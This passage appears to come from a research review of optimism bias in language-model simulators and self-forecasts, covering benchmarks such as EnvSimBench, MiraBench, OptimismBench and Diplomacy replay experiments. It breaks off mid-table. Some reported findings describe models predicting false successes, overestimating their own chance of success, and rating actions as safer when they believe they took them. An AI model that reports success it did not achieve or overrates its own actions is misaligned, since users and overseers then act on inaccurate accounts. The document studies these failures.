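*EnvSimBench* reports results for failing and successful actions separately. To collect the actions, an agent running on GPT-4o mini made up to 30 tool calls in each of 191 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a login system with one-time passwords. Ordinary program code executed each call and recorded the state before, the reply and the state after. The benchmark contains 400 of these calls from 167 environments.

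Seven models received the full state before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code. Each had to predict the tool's reply and list the resulting changes to the state. The benchmark scores both by exact match.

| What the call really did | Samples | State afterwards exactly right | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 100% for every model | 15–95% |
| Succeeded and changed nothing | 80 | 97.5–100% | 62.5–85% |
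| Changed 1–2 items | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| Changed 3–6 items | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| Changed 7–12 items | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

On failing calls, all seven models correctly predicted that the state would stay the same. Accuracy fell sharply when a call changed several things at once. When a call made exactly five changes, no model predicted the state correctly more than 4% of the time. One such call, which verifies a one-time password, marks the password as used, updates the session and the count of attempts, and records the time. No model could know the exact time, and GPT-5.4 predicted none of the five changes.

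The reply was often right even when the predicted state was wrong. At five changes, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 90% of the time and the right state 2% of the time. An agent that looks one step ahead reads the reply, so the wrong state may not mislead it. In a longer rollout, a missing change could produce a false success later. If the simulated state doesn't record that the password has been used, a second login with the same password will probably work in the simulation, but a real system would reject it.

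Predicted replies are better evidence that a model recognises failure than a perfect score for unchanged states, because a simulator that never predicted any change would also score 100% on failing calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the exact error reply for 19 of the 20 failing calls and the exact success reply for all 25 calls that changed one item. The models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 80% to 95% of the error replies, which leaves one to four mismatches per model. Only these could be false successes, and some may be errors in different words.

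Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the error replies, most likely because of formatting. The real software returns a structured record with one field that marks the call as failed and another that contains the message. Claude returned only the message, for example "Security not found", which an agent would still read as an error. In one case, however, Claude replied "Workout scheduled successfully" to a call that had failed, even though it correctly predicted that the state would not change. Scoring only the state would have missed this error, and the reply is what an agent sees.

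Twenty failing calls are also too few to rule out a moderate bias. A simulator that misjudged 14% of failing calls would still get all 20 right about one time in 20. *EnvSimBench* adds a larger set with 100 calls for each number of state changes from 0 to 12. The models scored 98–100% on the calls that changed nothing, but this group does not separate failed calls from successful ones that left the state unchanged. Models that could reason before answering showed the same pattern on the original 400 calls, scoring 99–100% on calls that left the state unchanged and 19–25% on the others.

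Models also sometimes predicted failure for calls that succeeded. In one sample, a call marks a task as completed, and the supplied state lists that task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the software would not find the task. *EnvSimBench* attributes such errors to models' general knowledge of how task software usually works, which can override the facts they are given. The same tendency could lead models to wrongly predict success when a call of that kind usually succeeds.

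*EnvSimBench* also offers some evidence that training data can cause the bias. It describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained only on successful calls that changed the state. On the 100 calls that failed or changed nothing, the model got no replies right and tended to write success messages instead, although it predicted the right state 96% of the time. A version trained on a mixture that included 1,000 failing calls and 1,000 calls that changed nothing got 78% of the replies right. Exact matching makes the 0% look somewhat worse than it is, since a harmless success message with the wrong wording also counts as an error. Still, both versions began as the same model and differed mainly in their training data, so comparing them is a suitable test of this cause.

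### Failures with a visible cause

The models in *EnvSimBench* were given the state and the tool's code, which an agent rarely has. The listed failures include a request for a security that is not in the database and a call that breaks a rule about which of two settings to supply. A model can find the cause of either failure by checking the state or reading the code. For the out-of-memory prediction in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the script also contained the information needed to foresee the error.

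An agent booking a room sees the web page but not the booking system's code or database. These results most plausibly mean that current models can often predict a failure when its cause is visible, and that hidden causes account for many of their false successes during lookahead. This is an inference, because *EnvSimBench* gave every model the code and the full state. A direct test would repeat the same calls with the code removed, then with parts of the state hidden, and check whether F rises faster than W. *EnvSimBench* warns that its results need separate validation for environments whose rules are implicit.

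GPT-4o mini made all the calls, and the other models only predicted the results of those calls, so F could be higher for an agent that simulates its own proposals.

### Robot simulators that show success

*MiraBench*, the test of robot simulators that predict video, provides more direct evidence of optimism. Yang and colleagues kept the starting scene the same but spoiled successful motions in six ways: they weakened the grip, opened the hand too early, put the hand out of step with the arm, shook the arms, twisted the wrists, or made the arm overshoot the object. For simulators that take written instructions instead of joint positions, they described the fault in words, such as a robot trying to pick up an apple with only 0.1 newton of grip force.

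Human annotators then judged whether the predicted video still ended in success. They labelled 88 videos from three models:

| Simulator | Videos | Success shown despite the fault |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | 30 | 60.0% |
| Happy Horse | 29 | 37.9% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 29 | 0% |

These percentages estimate F only if the altered motions really fail, and most of those that Xu and colleagues executed did not.

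To cover all 12 model configurations, Yang and colleagues used an automatic judge to compare late frames from the normal and altered videos. The judge counted the simulator as biased if most of the frames looked the same. By this measure, nine of the 12 missed the effect of the fault more than half the time. The rates ranged from 12.8% for Wan2.1 to 87.2% for two versions of DreamDojo-14B. The judge agreed with human labels on 87.8% of a test set.

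Two videos with similar frames may both show failure. This may be true of many of DreamDojo-14B's matching pairs, since before further training the model completed only 18% of tasks even with normal motions. The paper also gives conflicting figures for its broader human judgment of bias. A table from the pilot study gives 23.3% for DreamDojo-2B and 50.0% for Wan2.1, while the later analysis gives 83.3% and 3.4%. The later figures fit the paper's discussion better, but the conflict makes any precise ranking of the models unreliable.

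Further training on successful demonstrations raised the share of normal tasks that the simulator DreamDojo-2B completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of faults reflected in its predictions from 48.7% to 23.1%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved just as much on normal tasks, but its score on faults stayed at 12.8%. One would expect this pattern if a model learned from its training videos that attempts succeed, though the drop in the smaller model also depends on the imperfect frame comparison.

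In the clearest case, the instruction included the failure. It described a robot that grasps a milk carton on a plate, "then attempts to lift the carton but failed", but Wan2.2 generated a video in which the robot lifts the carton cleanly. The objects looked right in all 16 sampled frames, so a test of visual quality would have given the video a perfect score.

Yang and colleagues explain such cases with a simple model. The simulator combines what usually happens in a scene with what the particular action implies:

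probability of a video ∝ (how likely it is given the scene) × (how well it fits the action).

Suppose success was 19 times as common as failure in a simulator's training videos of a certain scene, and the simulator treats a weak grip as evidence favouring failure by 5 to 1. The odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of success, a probability of about 79%. The weak grip lowers the predicted probability of success from 95%, but not enough to change the prediction to failure.

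Video simulators are not always this optimistic. *WMPO* (2025) describes a robot simulator that learned that a misaligned square piece will not fit onto a stick, and showed the attempt failing. In another case, its prediction was accurate until the last frame, where it failed to show the square getting stuck. *WMPO* describes such misses as relatively rare in its validation data but gives no rate, so its result is hard to compare with the *MiraBench* figures.

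### How far the video results apply to text

The *MiraBench* percentages should not serve as estimates for language-model agents. Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, whereas language models are also trained on error logs, bug reports and complaints. The faults also differ, since a weaker grip may change only a few numbers in a long list of joint positions, while an invalid command often contains a visible mistake. In *MiraBench*, the input contained the cause of the failure, which is often missing from a text agent's input.

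The explanation may carry over better than the numbers, since a small sign of trouble on a shop's page may not outweigh all the completed purchases a language model has read about. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found a parallel on the text side when existing language models were used to predict how users of an online platform would behave. The models predicted positive actions, such as engaging with a video or responding to an advertisement, far more often than real users took them. A model trained for the task did this less, and its accuracy improved most on the kinds of prediction that had been most exaggerated. The outcomes were people's choices rather than software responses, so the study supports a general lean towards positive outcomes but does not measure false predictions of success.

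Researchers could also adapt the *MiraBench* method to text. They would break a working command by changing an identifier or letting a login expire, then run it to confirm that it fails. Asking the simulator to predict the outcome of both versions would give F and W for closely matched actions. Making some faults visible in the simulator's input and hiding others would test directly whether hidden causes produce most of the false successes.

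## Forecasts: models estimating their own chance of success

In a forecast, the experimenter asks a model for the probability that something will work and compares the answer with what happens, whereas the one-step tests judge the text that a simulator writes. If the model is too confident in its forecasts as well, its optimism cannot come only from a habit of writing success messages.

When there is no outcome to check, the experimenter can ask the model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%.

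The two main measures for forecasts with known outcomes are overconfidence and discrimination. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher forecasts to tasks it will solve than to tasks it will fail. Researchers usually measure it by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

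A model can rank tasks well by its chance of success and still be poorly calibrated. If it adds 30 percentage points to every forecast, it is badly overconfident but ranks tasks as well as before. Like the constant bias b, this would not change which simulated action looks best, but it would lead an agent to attempt tasks it should decline.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks. Each model was warned that failure would have serious consequences, then estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt. It attempted the task separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence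 fell steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it accepted. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

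Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after the model had seen its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at recognising which tasks they could solve.

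The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, since each accepted contracts above some threshold of confidence and declined those below it, but the forecasts were too optimistic. If a contract pays $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, a model that forecasts a 70% chance of success when its real chance is 40% expects to gain 40 cents by accepting, but loses 20 cents on average.

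Newer models are still overconfident on command-line work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models only the descriptions of tasks from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, and asked them to estimate their chance of success on each task.

| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
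|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Some agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) were further off, predicting 77% success and achieving 22%.

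Results on individual tasks suggest that a model may base its forecast on how hard a task looks without allowing enough for its own ability. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a Terminal-Bench task involving authentication over a network connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B did give a low forecast, 18%, on another task, which it solved once in 32 attempts.

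These results are only indirect evidence about simulated actions. A model that forecasts its success on a coding task has not yet written the code, so it is mainly estimating its own skill. A simulator instead predicts how the environment will respond to a specific command. A model could overestimate its programming skill and still predict accurately that a given program will crash.

### Forecasts made during a task

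Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it sees results, using 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the bugs they went on to fix and more slowly on those they did not. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

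*BAGEN* studies how well agents estimate their remaining budget, and it separates forecasting from acting. The researchers recorded an agent working without a budget limit, then showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. The study tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The budget was usually a number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but the warehouse also had limits on money, time and storage.

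All 20 pairings of model and environment produced optimistic misses, meaning ranges that lay below the true figure. Optimistic misses outnumbered pessimistic ones at every stage of the runs, and within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic.

The models' statements that a task is impossible are closer to a prediction of success or failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they changed their answer sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In runs that succeeded, they wrongly called the task impossible in only 2% to 7% of checks. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first describes one stage of the run and the second covers all stages. Still, they correspond to a high F (failures mistaken for success) and a low W (successes mistaken for failure), the pattern of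 an optimistic bias.

Models rarely predicted failure, but those predictions were useful. Stopping a run the first time the model judged it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On the box-pushing puzzles, training on examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Longer training also made it judge more tasks impossible, so part of the gain may come from a general shift towards that answer.

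Agents tend to overestimate their own working time, which is the opposite error. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the tasks with no time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated on 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. Sol overestimated about threefold on average, and the other two by 30% to 40%.

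The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. *AgentTime* tested newer agents, which made their forecasts before starting. They also estimated minutes, which depend on how fast the provider's computers generate text. An agent that stops too early because it wrongly thinks it has finished would also take less time than it forecast, so an overestimate of time need not mean that the agent is cautious about success. *AgentTime* is at least a reason not to conclude from *BAGEN* that agents generally underestimate the resources a task will take.

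### OptimismBench: asking for success and for failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied judgments with no known right answer. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar, or a clothing shop considering online sales. In one question, a model estimated the probability of the good outcome. In a separate question about the same scenario, it estimated the probability of the bad one. Cho and Koshiyama call this an inverted pair and score it as

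skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

If a model gives the student a 65% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of failing, the second answer implies a 55% chance of passing. The skew is 65 − 55 = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call positive skew optimistic and negative skew pessimistic.

By this definition, 14 of the 16 models tested were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two pessimistic models were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. The skew vanished in 15 control questions that stated the probability, for example that a graduate programme accepts 25% of applicants, because all the models repeated the stated figure. The inconsistency therefore arises when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

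The skew was hard to remove with instructions. GPT-5.4's skew was +10 points, and when Cho and Koshiyama warned it that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average estimate fell by about 3.6. Changes to the scenario affected estimates far more. Adding one sentence of good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and adding one of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10.

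However, the measure doesn't justify the word "optimistic". The formula can be rewritten as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping success and failure doesn't change the result. A positive skew therefore means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. A model that gave every student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing would have a skew of zero, even if half of them failed.

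Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown for six models shows this. The last column below averages the chance of success from the first question with the chance implied by the second.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
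| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic, yet averaging each model's answers to the two questions gives a 47% chance of success for both. Haiku's positive skew comes entirely from overestimating the chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini overestimated the chance of both outcomes, which they distinguish from optimism in one direction.

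The result still matters for agents, because a designer normally asks only whether an action will work. GPT-5.4's estimates of the chance of success average about 54% when it is asked whether an action will work and about 45% when it is asked whether the action will fail, so the designer would get the more favourable of two inconsistent answers. Asking both questions and averaging the two estimates would remove this effect of wording, but not any error they share.

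### Before and after post-training

Post-training is one of the suspected causes of an optimistic simulator. To examine it, Cho and Koshiyama put their questions to 11 models before and after post-training. Most were open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
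| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |

After post-training, the skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. It moved closer to zero in three of the Qwen models but ended further from zero in the two smallest Qwen3 models. The Llama models all ended with a positive skew, although three had started with a negative one. The skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0 in Gemma-2-2b and fell slightly in Mistral-Small-24B, but only 11% of Mistral-Small-24B's answers before post-training were in a usable format. That share was about 60% for the two Llama-3.1 models.

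Each pair shares its architecture and earlier training, so post-training is the most likely cause of these shifts. But it moved the two families in opposite directions, so the results do not support a general claim that post-training makes models optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that the families differ because of what developers reward, with Llama's training emphasising helpfulness and Qwen's truthfulness, but they did not test this.

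The skew also cannot show whether post-training makes a model expect its own actions to succeed, because the scenarios describe other people's situations.

### Whether it matters who is acting

The idea that a model is more optimistic about an action when the prompt attributes it to the model has some support from an experiment by Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They had one model, Claude v1.3, choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to its choices. In that model, a player updates the expected value V of a machine after each reward r by

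V ← V + α(r − V),

where α, the learning rate, sets how strongly a surprise changes the estimate. Schubert and colleagues fitted one rate for good surprises and another for bad ones.

For the machines it had chosen, Claude's learning rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Suppose Claude expects 25 cents from a machine that pays either 50 cents or nothing. A win raises its estimate to about 47 cents, and a loss on the next play lowers it only to about 42 cents, although the two plays paid an average of 25 cents.

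In a second experiment, Claude was also shown what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, and it gave more weight to bad surprises about that machine. In a third, the prompt attributed some plays to "someone else", and Claude learned equally from good and bad surprises on those plays. It therefore gave more weight to good surprises only for its own choices. This bias is not necessarily a flaw, since small neural networks that Schubert and colleagues trained to play such games well learned the same pattern.

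*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when the prompt presents it neutrally. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more confident in an earlier answer when it could see that answer. But advice against its answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it would have moved an ideal reasoner's, while supportive advice had close to the ideal effect.

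These tests measure how a model judges answers or actions it has already produced. A lookahead agent similarly simulates an action it has just proposed, so it may rate that action too favourably. The overreaction to criticism suggests that an agent could also abandon a good plan too quickly after a discouraging result, real or simulated.

Other results give the idea less support. Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in their scenarios from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend, and the skew moved by less than two points in both models they tested. This is a weak test because the model had not chosen anything in the scenario. In a preliminary study in *AgentTime*, forecasts did depend on who would do the task. Claude Fable 5 forecast that a skilled human would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about three times as long. This could reflect a real difference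 in speed.

The asymmetry can reverse when a model only observes. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk as new evidence arrived, and signs of worsening moved the estimates more than equally strong signs of improvement. When the evidence was strong, worsening had the larger effect in 67% of comparisons and improvement in 27%. This result fits the view that a model favours good news only about its own choices, but the medical setting may also encourage caution, and the experiment did not vary who was acting.

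A model may also have little special knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their measured behaviour. The descriptions had an average agreement score of 0.04, while predictions that assumed a model behaves like other models scored 0.53. This may be why Qwen3.5-9B gave the same 88% forecast as the much stronger GLM-5.2 on a task that Qwen never solved.

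### Why a forecast can differ from a simulation

A forecast is a single number, while a simulator must produce a particular reply. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 similar commands has a 60% chance of working, and 60 of them do. The forecast is perfectly calibrated because the stated probability matches the observed frequency. The model then simulates each command once.

If the model always writes the most likely reply, it predicts success 100 times. It misses all 40 failures, so F is 100%, W is 0% and the predicted success rate is 40 points too high. If it picks replies at random in proportion to its estimate, it predicts success about 60 times. The overall rate is right, but the model still predicts success for 60% of the failing commands and failure for 40% of the working ones, because its estimate doesn't distinguish between them. A model that forecasts accurately can therefore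 still produce very optimistic simulations.

A model may also be more optimistic in its forecast than in its simulation. It may give a high probability at a glance, then notice a missing file or an invalid argument when it writes out the result step by step. An overconfident forecast therefore does not prove that the same model would simulate a success.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods for predicting how groups of people behave in psychological experiments. A model either stated the whole distribution of responses in a single answer or simulated one person at a time, with the results then added up. Stated distributions tended to be more accurate for general-purpose models, while simulated ones tended to be more accurate for models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second among all the models at simulating individuals and last at stating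 the distribution. The study covered human behaviour rather than software, but it shows that a model's predictions can depend on the method.

Forecasts usually concern a whole task, whereas lookahead has to compare actions within the same task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step, with a reward for matching the final outcome. In ALFWorld, the average difference between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's confidence at the first step already predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was much less useful for distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Lookahead needs something closer to this second ability.

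## Replay experiments: plans made in simulation and run for real

An agent may complete a task in simulation, for example by reaching a confirmation page for a room booking, when the same clicks on the real website would achieve nothing. Replay experiments are designed to detect such cases. The agent works through the task in a simulator, which generates a response to each action, until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. A program then executes the same actions in the same order in the real environment. The experimenter records whether the task succeeded in the simulator and whether it succeeded in the real environment. The optimism gap is the difference between the two success rates over many tasks.

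In a replay experiment, unlike in a one-step test, the agent reads each prediction before choosing its next action, and each new prediction starts from the previous one. The result therefore includes errors that build up over several steps and errors that the agent encounters because of the actions it chose.

Researchers usually add a third run, in which the agent works in the real environment from the start. They label the success rate inside the world model WM, the rate after replay W2R ("world model to real") and the rate of direct work Real. The optimism gap splits into two parts:

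WM − W2R = (WM − Real) + (Real − W2R).

WM − Real is positive when tasks are easier in the simulation than in reality. Real − W2R is positive when the agent does worse by following a recorded plan than by reacting to real results. A plan can be a false success even when the simulated task is no easier than the real one. For example, if the simulator puts a soap bottle in the wrong cabinet, the agent can open that cabinet, take the bottle and finish the task with no less effort than it would have needed in reality. The replay then fails because the real cabinet is empty.

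The gap therefore matters most for agents that settle on a whole plan before they act, as MCP-Cosmos does. It overstates the damage for agents like WebDreamer, which read the real page after every action.

### Diplomacy with hidden and known opponents

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* reports large optimism gaps and tests one of their causes. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture territories called supply centres. Each round, the players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. A program called the engine applies the rules, so anyone who knows all the orders can work out the next board exactly, but a player doesn't know what the others will order. The game is a good test of hidden state because the experimenter can show the simulator the other players' orders or withhold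 them.

The replay experiment starts from 500 boards taken from games between people. The agent plays one side for ten rounds and succeeds if it ends with at least as many supply centres as it had at the start. The agent and its six opponents are all copies of DipNet, a neural network that imitates human players and always gives its most likely orders. Language models only simulate the board. The experiment therefore measures a language model's errors in simulating another program's plans, not its own.

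Two of the simulators, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, worked from a prompt. The other two were small Qwen3 models fine-tuned on 20,000 recorded transitions. During the replay, the opponents chose new orders after seeing the real board, and the engine ignored any of the agent's orders that were illegal on that board. DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the engine.

| Simulator | Opponents' orders | Success in simulation (WM) | Success when replayed (W2R) | Optimism gap |
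|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hidden | 82.8% | 41.2% | +41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% | +40.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% | +43.8 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Hidden | 61.0% | 38.0% | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Known | 55.8% | 50.8% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Known | 55.6% | 50.6% | +5.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Known | 41.0% | 41.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Known | 18.2% | 34.2% | −16.0 |

With the opponents' orders hidden, three of the four simulators showed success in more than 80% of games, but their success rates fell by about half on replay. The formula for the optimism gap implies that F, the share of failing plans that look successful in simulation, is at least the gap divided by the share of plans that really fail. This minimum is 71% (41.6/58.8) for Qwen3-1.7B and 73% for GPT-6-Sol.

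With Qwen3-1.7B as the simulator, both parts of the gap were large. The agent succeeded 17.8 points more often in simulation than in direct play, and 23.8 points less often when following the recorded plan than in direct play. With GPT-6-Luna, the agent succeeded slightly less often in simulated games (61.0%) than in real ones (65.0%), so the whole gap comes from plans that did not fit the real board.

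Once the simulator knew the opponents' orders, the gap for the Qwen3 models fell from about 41 points to 5, and GPT-6-Sol's disappeared, as we would expect if hidden state caused most of the errors. GPT-6-Luna's gap was negative because it often failed to keep the board valid for all ten rounds and the researchers counted those simulated games as failures, so the negative gap is not a sign of caution.

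The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the agent with a version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-1.7B as the simulator, the gap was 38.8 points when the opponents' orders were hidden and 5.4 points when they were known.

Not knowing the opponents' orders could make a simulator too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. One likely reason it is too optimistic is that it has to write a single next board. The agent loses a supply centre only if an opponent successfully attacks it, and each particular attack may be unlikely even when some attack is probable. A simulator that always writes the most likely board would therefore leave out most attacks. The study does not test this explanation, but it recommends that agents plan against a range of possible orders from opponents instead of a single prediction.

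More training data did not make up for not knowing the opponents' orders. When the training set grew from 20,000 to 320,000 transitions, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy at predicting the whole next board rose from 59.7% to 88.4% if it knew all the orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% if it knew just the agent's own. Asking the fine-tuned models to predict the opponents' orders before the board added only about two points.

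The simulator trained on 320,000 transitions was still optimistic. DipNet played from 2,000 starting boards, once in the engine and once inside this simulator, with the opponents' orders hidden. It succeeded in 72.5% of the simulated games and 62.9% of the real ones. The 9.6-point difference is smaller than the 17.8 points for the simulator trained on 20,000 transitions, but the two comparisons used different starting boards, and DipNet's play was slightly random in this one. The researchers did not replay these games, so the optimism gap can't be calculated for them.

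They did use the simulated games as training data, where any false successes would teach a new agent to copy bad play. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B agent to imitate the winning side in 1,000 successful games. It succeeded in 47.5% of test games after training on real games and 43.0% after training on simulated ones. Training on 2,000 games instead raised these rates to 54.0% and 47.5%. Simulated games were useful, but adding more of them helped less than adding more real ones.

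### Imagined effects and the number of candidates

The same simulators often predicted that the agent's orders would make a difference when they would not. The researchers took recorded positions, replaced the agent's orders with alternatives, and compared each model's predictions of the next board under both versions with the engine's results. In some cases, the engine produced the same board either way, perhaps because a move ordered in one version would have failed. With only the agent's orders as input, the models predicted a difference in 40.4% to 59.6% of these cases. When the new orders did change the board, the models missed the effect only 4.8% to 6.0% of the time.

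These figures do not measure optimism, because they do not separate good effects from bad ones. They still matter for lookahead, because the agent chooses between actions by their predicted differences. Supplying the opponents' orders reduced the rate of imagined effects to about 30% for the fine-tuned models but raised it above 80% for the two GPT-6 models. Part of that rise is random variation, since GPT-6-Sol gave consistent answers in only three of 17 groups of identical prompts.

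In the next experiment, an agent chose among up to ten sets of orders at each movement round. The simulator predicted the board after each set. The agent counted the supply centres it would own, added 0.1 for each surviving unit, and executed the set with the highest total. When the simulator was given the opponents' orders, considering more candidates led to larger real gains, and with ten candidates the simulator trained on 320,000 transitions was almost as useful as the engine. Without the opponents' orders, the agent gained almost nothing from the same simulator.

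The researchers then gave that simulator up to 32 candidates and compared the predicted gain of each chosen set with its real gain. The predicted gain rose with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not. The optimizer's curse produces this pattern when a simulator's ranking is nearly all error. If the predictions had carried useful information, the real gain could still have risen a little despite the curse. Better candidates were available, since the agent found them when it knew the opponents' orders.

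The study's other setting is Polymarket, an online market where people bet on future events. A share's price, between 0 and 1, reflects the estimated chance of the event. Replay is impossible because nobody can rerun the market with different trades, so the researchers asked models how the price would respond if a trader reversed all the orders placed in an hour. They then compared the answers with average responses in past trades. GPT-6-Sol predicted responses 2.9 times as large as the average, and GPT-6-Luna 1.7 times. Both prompted models seem to exaggerate the effect of a trader's own actions, though average past responses are only a rough standard. The fine-tuned models predicted responses slightly smaller than the average, but got the direction right only about half the time.

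In Polymarket, hidden information harmed price predictions less when the agent's own action was the main influence on the result. For Qwen3-1.7B, knowing the other traders' orders improved price predictions by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when it placed a large order.

### Small average gaps when the agent acts alone

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, ran replay experiments in four text environments where nothing happens unless the agent acts. These were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld (a collection of text adventure games whose instructions spell out the steps) and WebShop (an imitation online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as simulators, using 40,000 recorded runs for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop. GPT-4o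 had produced the runs, which included both successes and failures. At each step, the simulator predicted the next text and whether the task was complete.

Seven agents, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked in the real environments and inside both simulators. Li and colleagues summarise the results with a consistency ratio:

CR = W2R/Real.

A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulator succeed as often as direct play. The ratio leaves out WM, the success rate an agent planning inside the simulator would see, so it cannot show optimism. The table adds the optimism gap, calculated from averages over the seven agents.

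| Environment | Simulator | Real | WM | W2R | CR | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | −1.0 |
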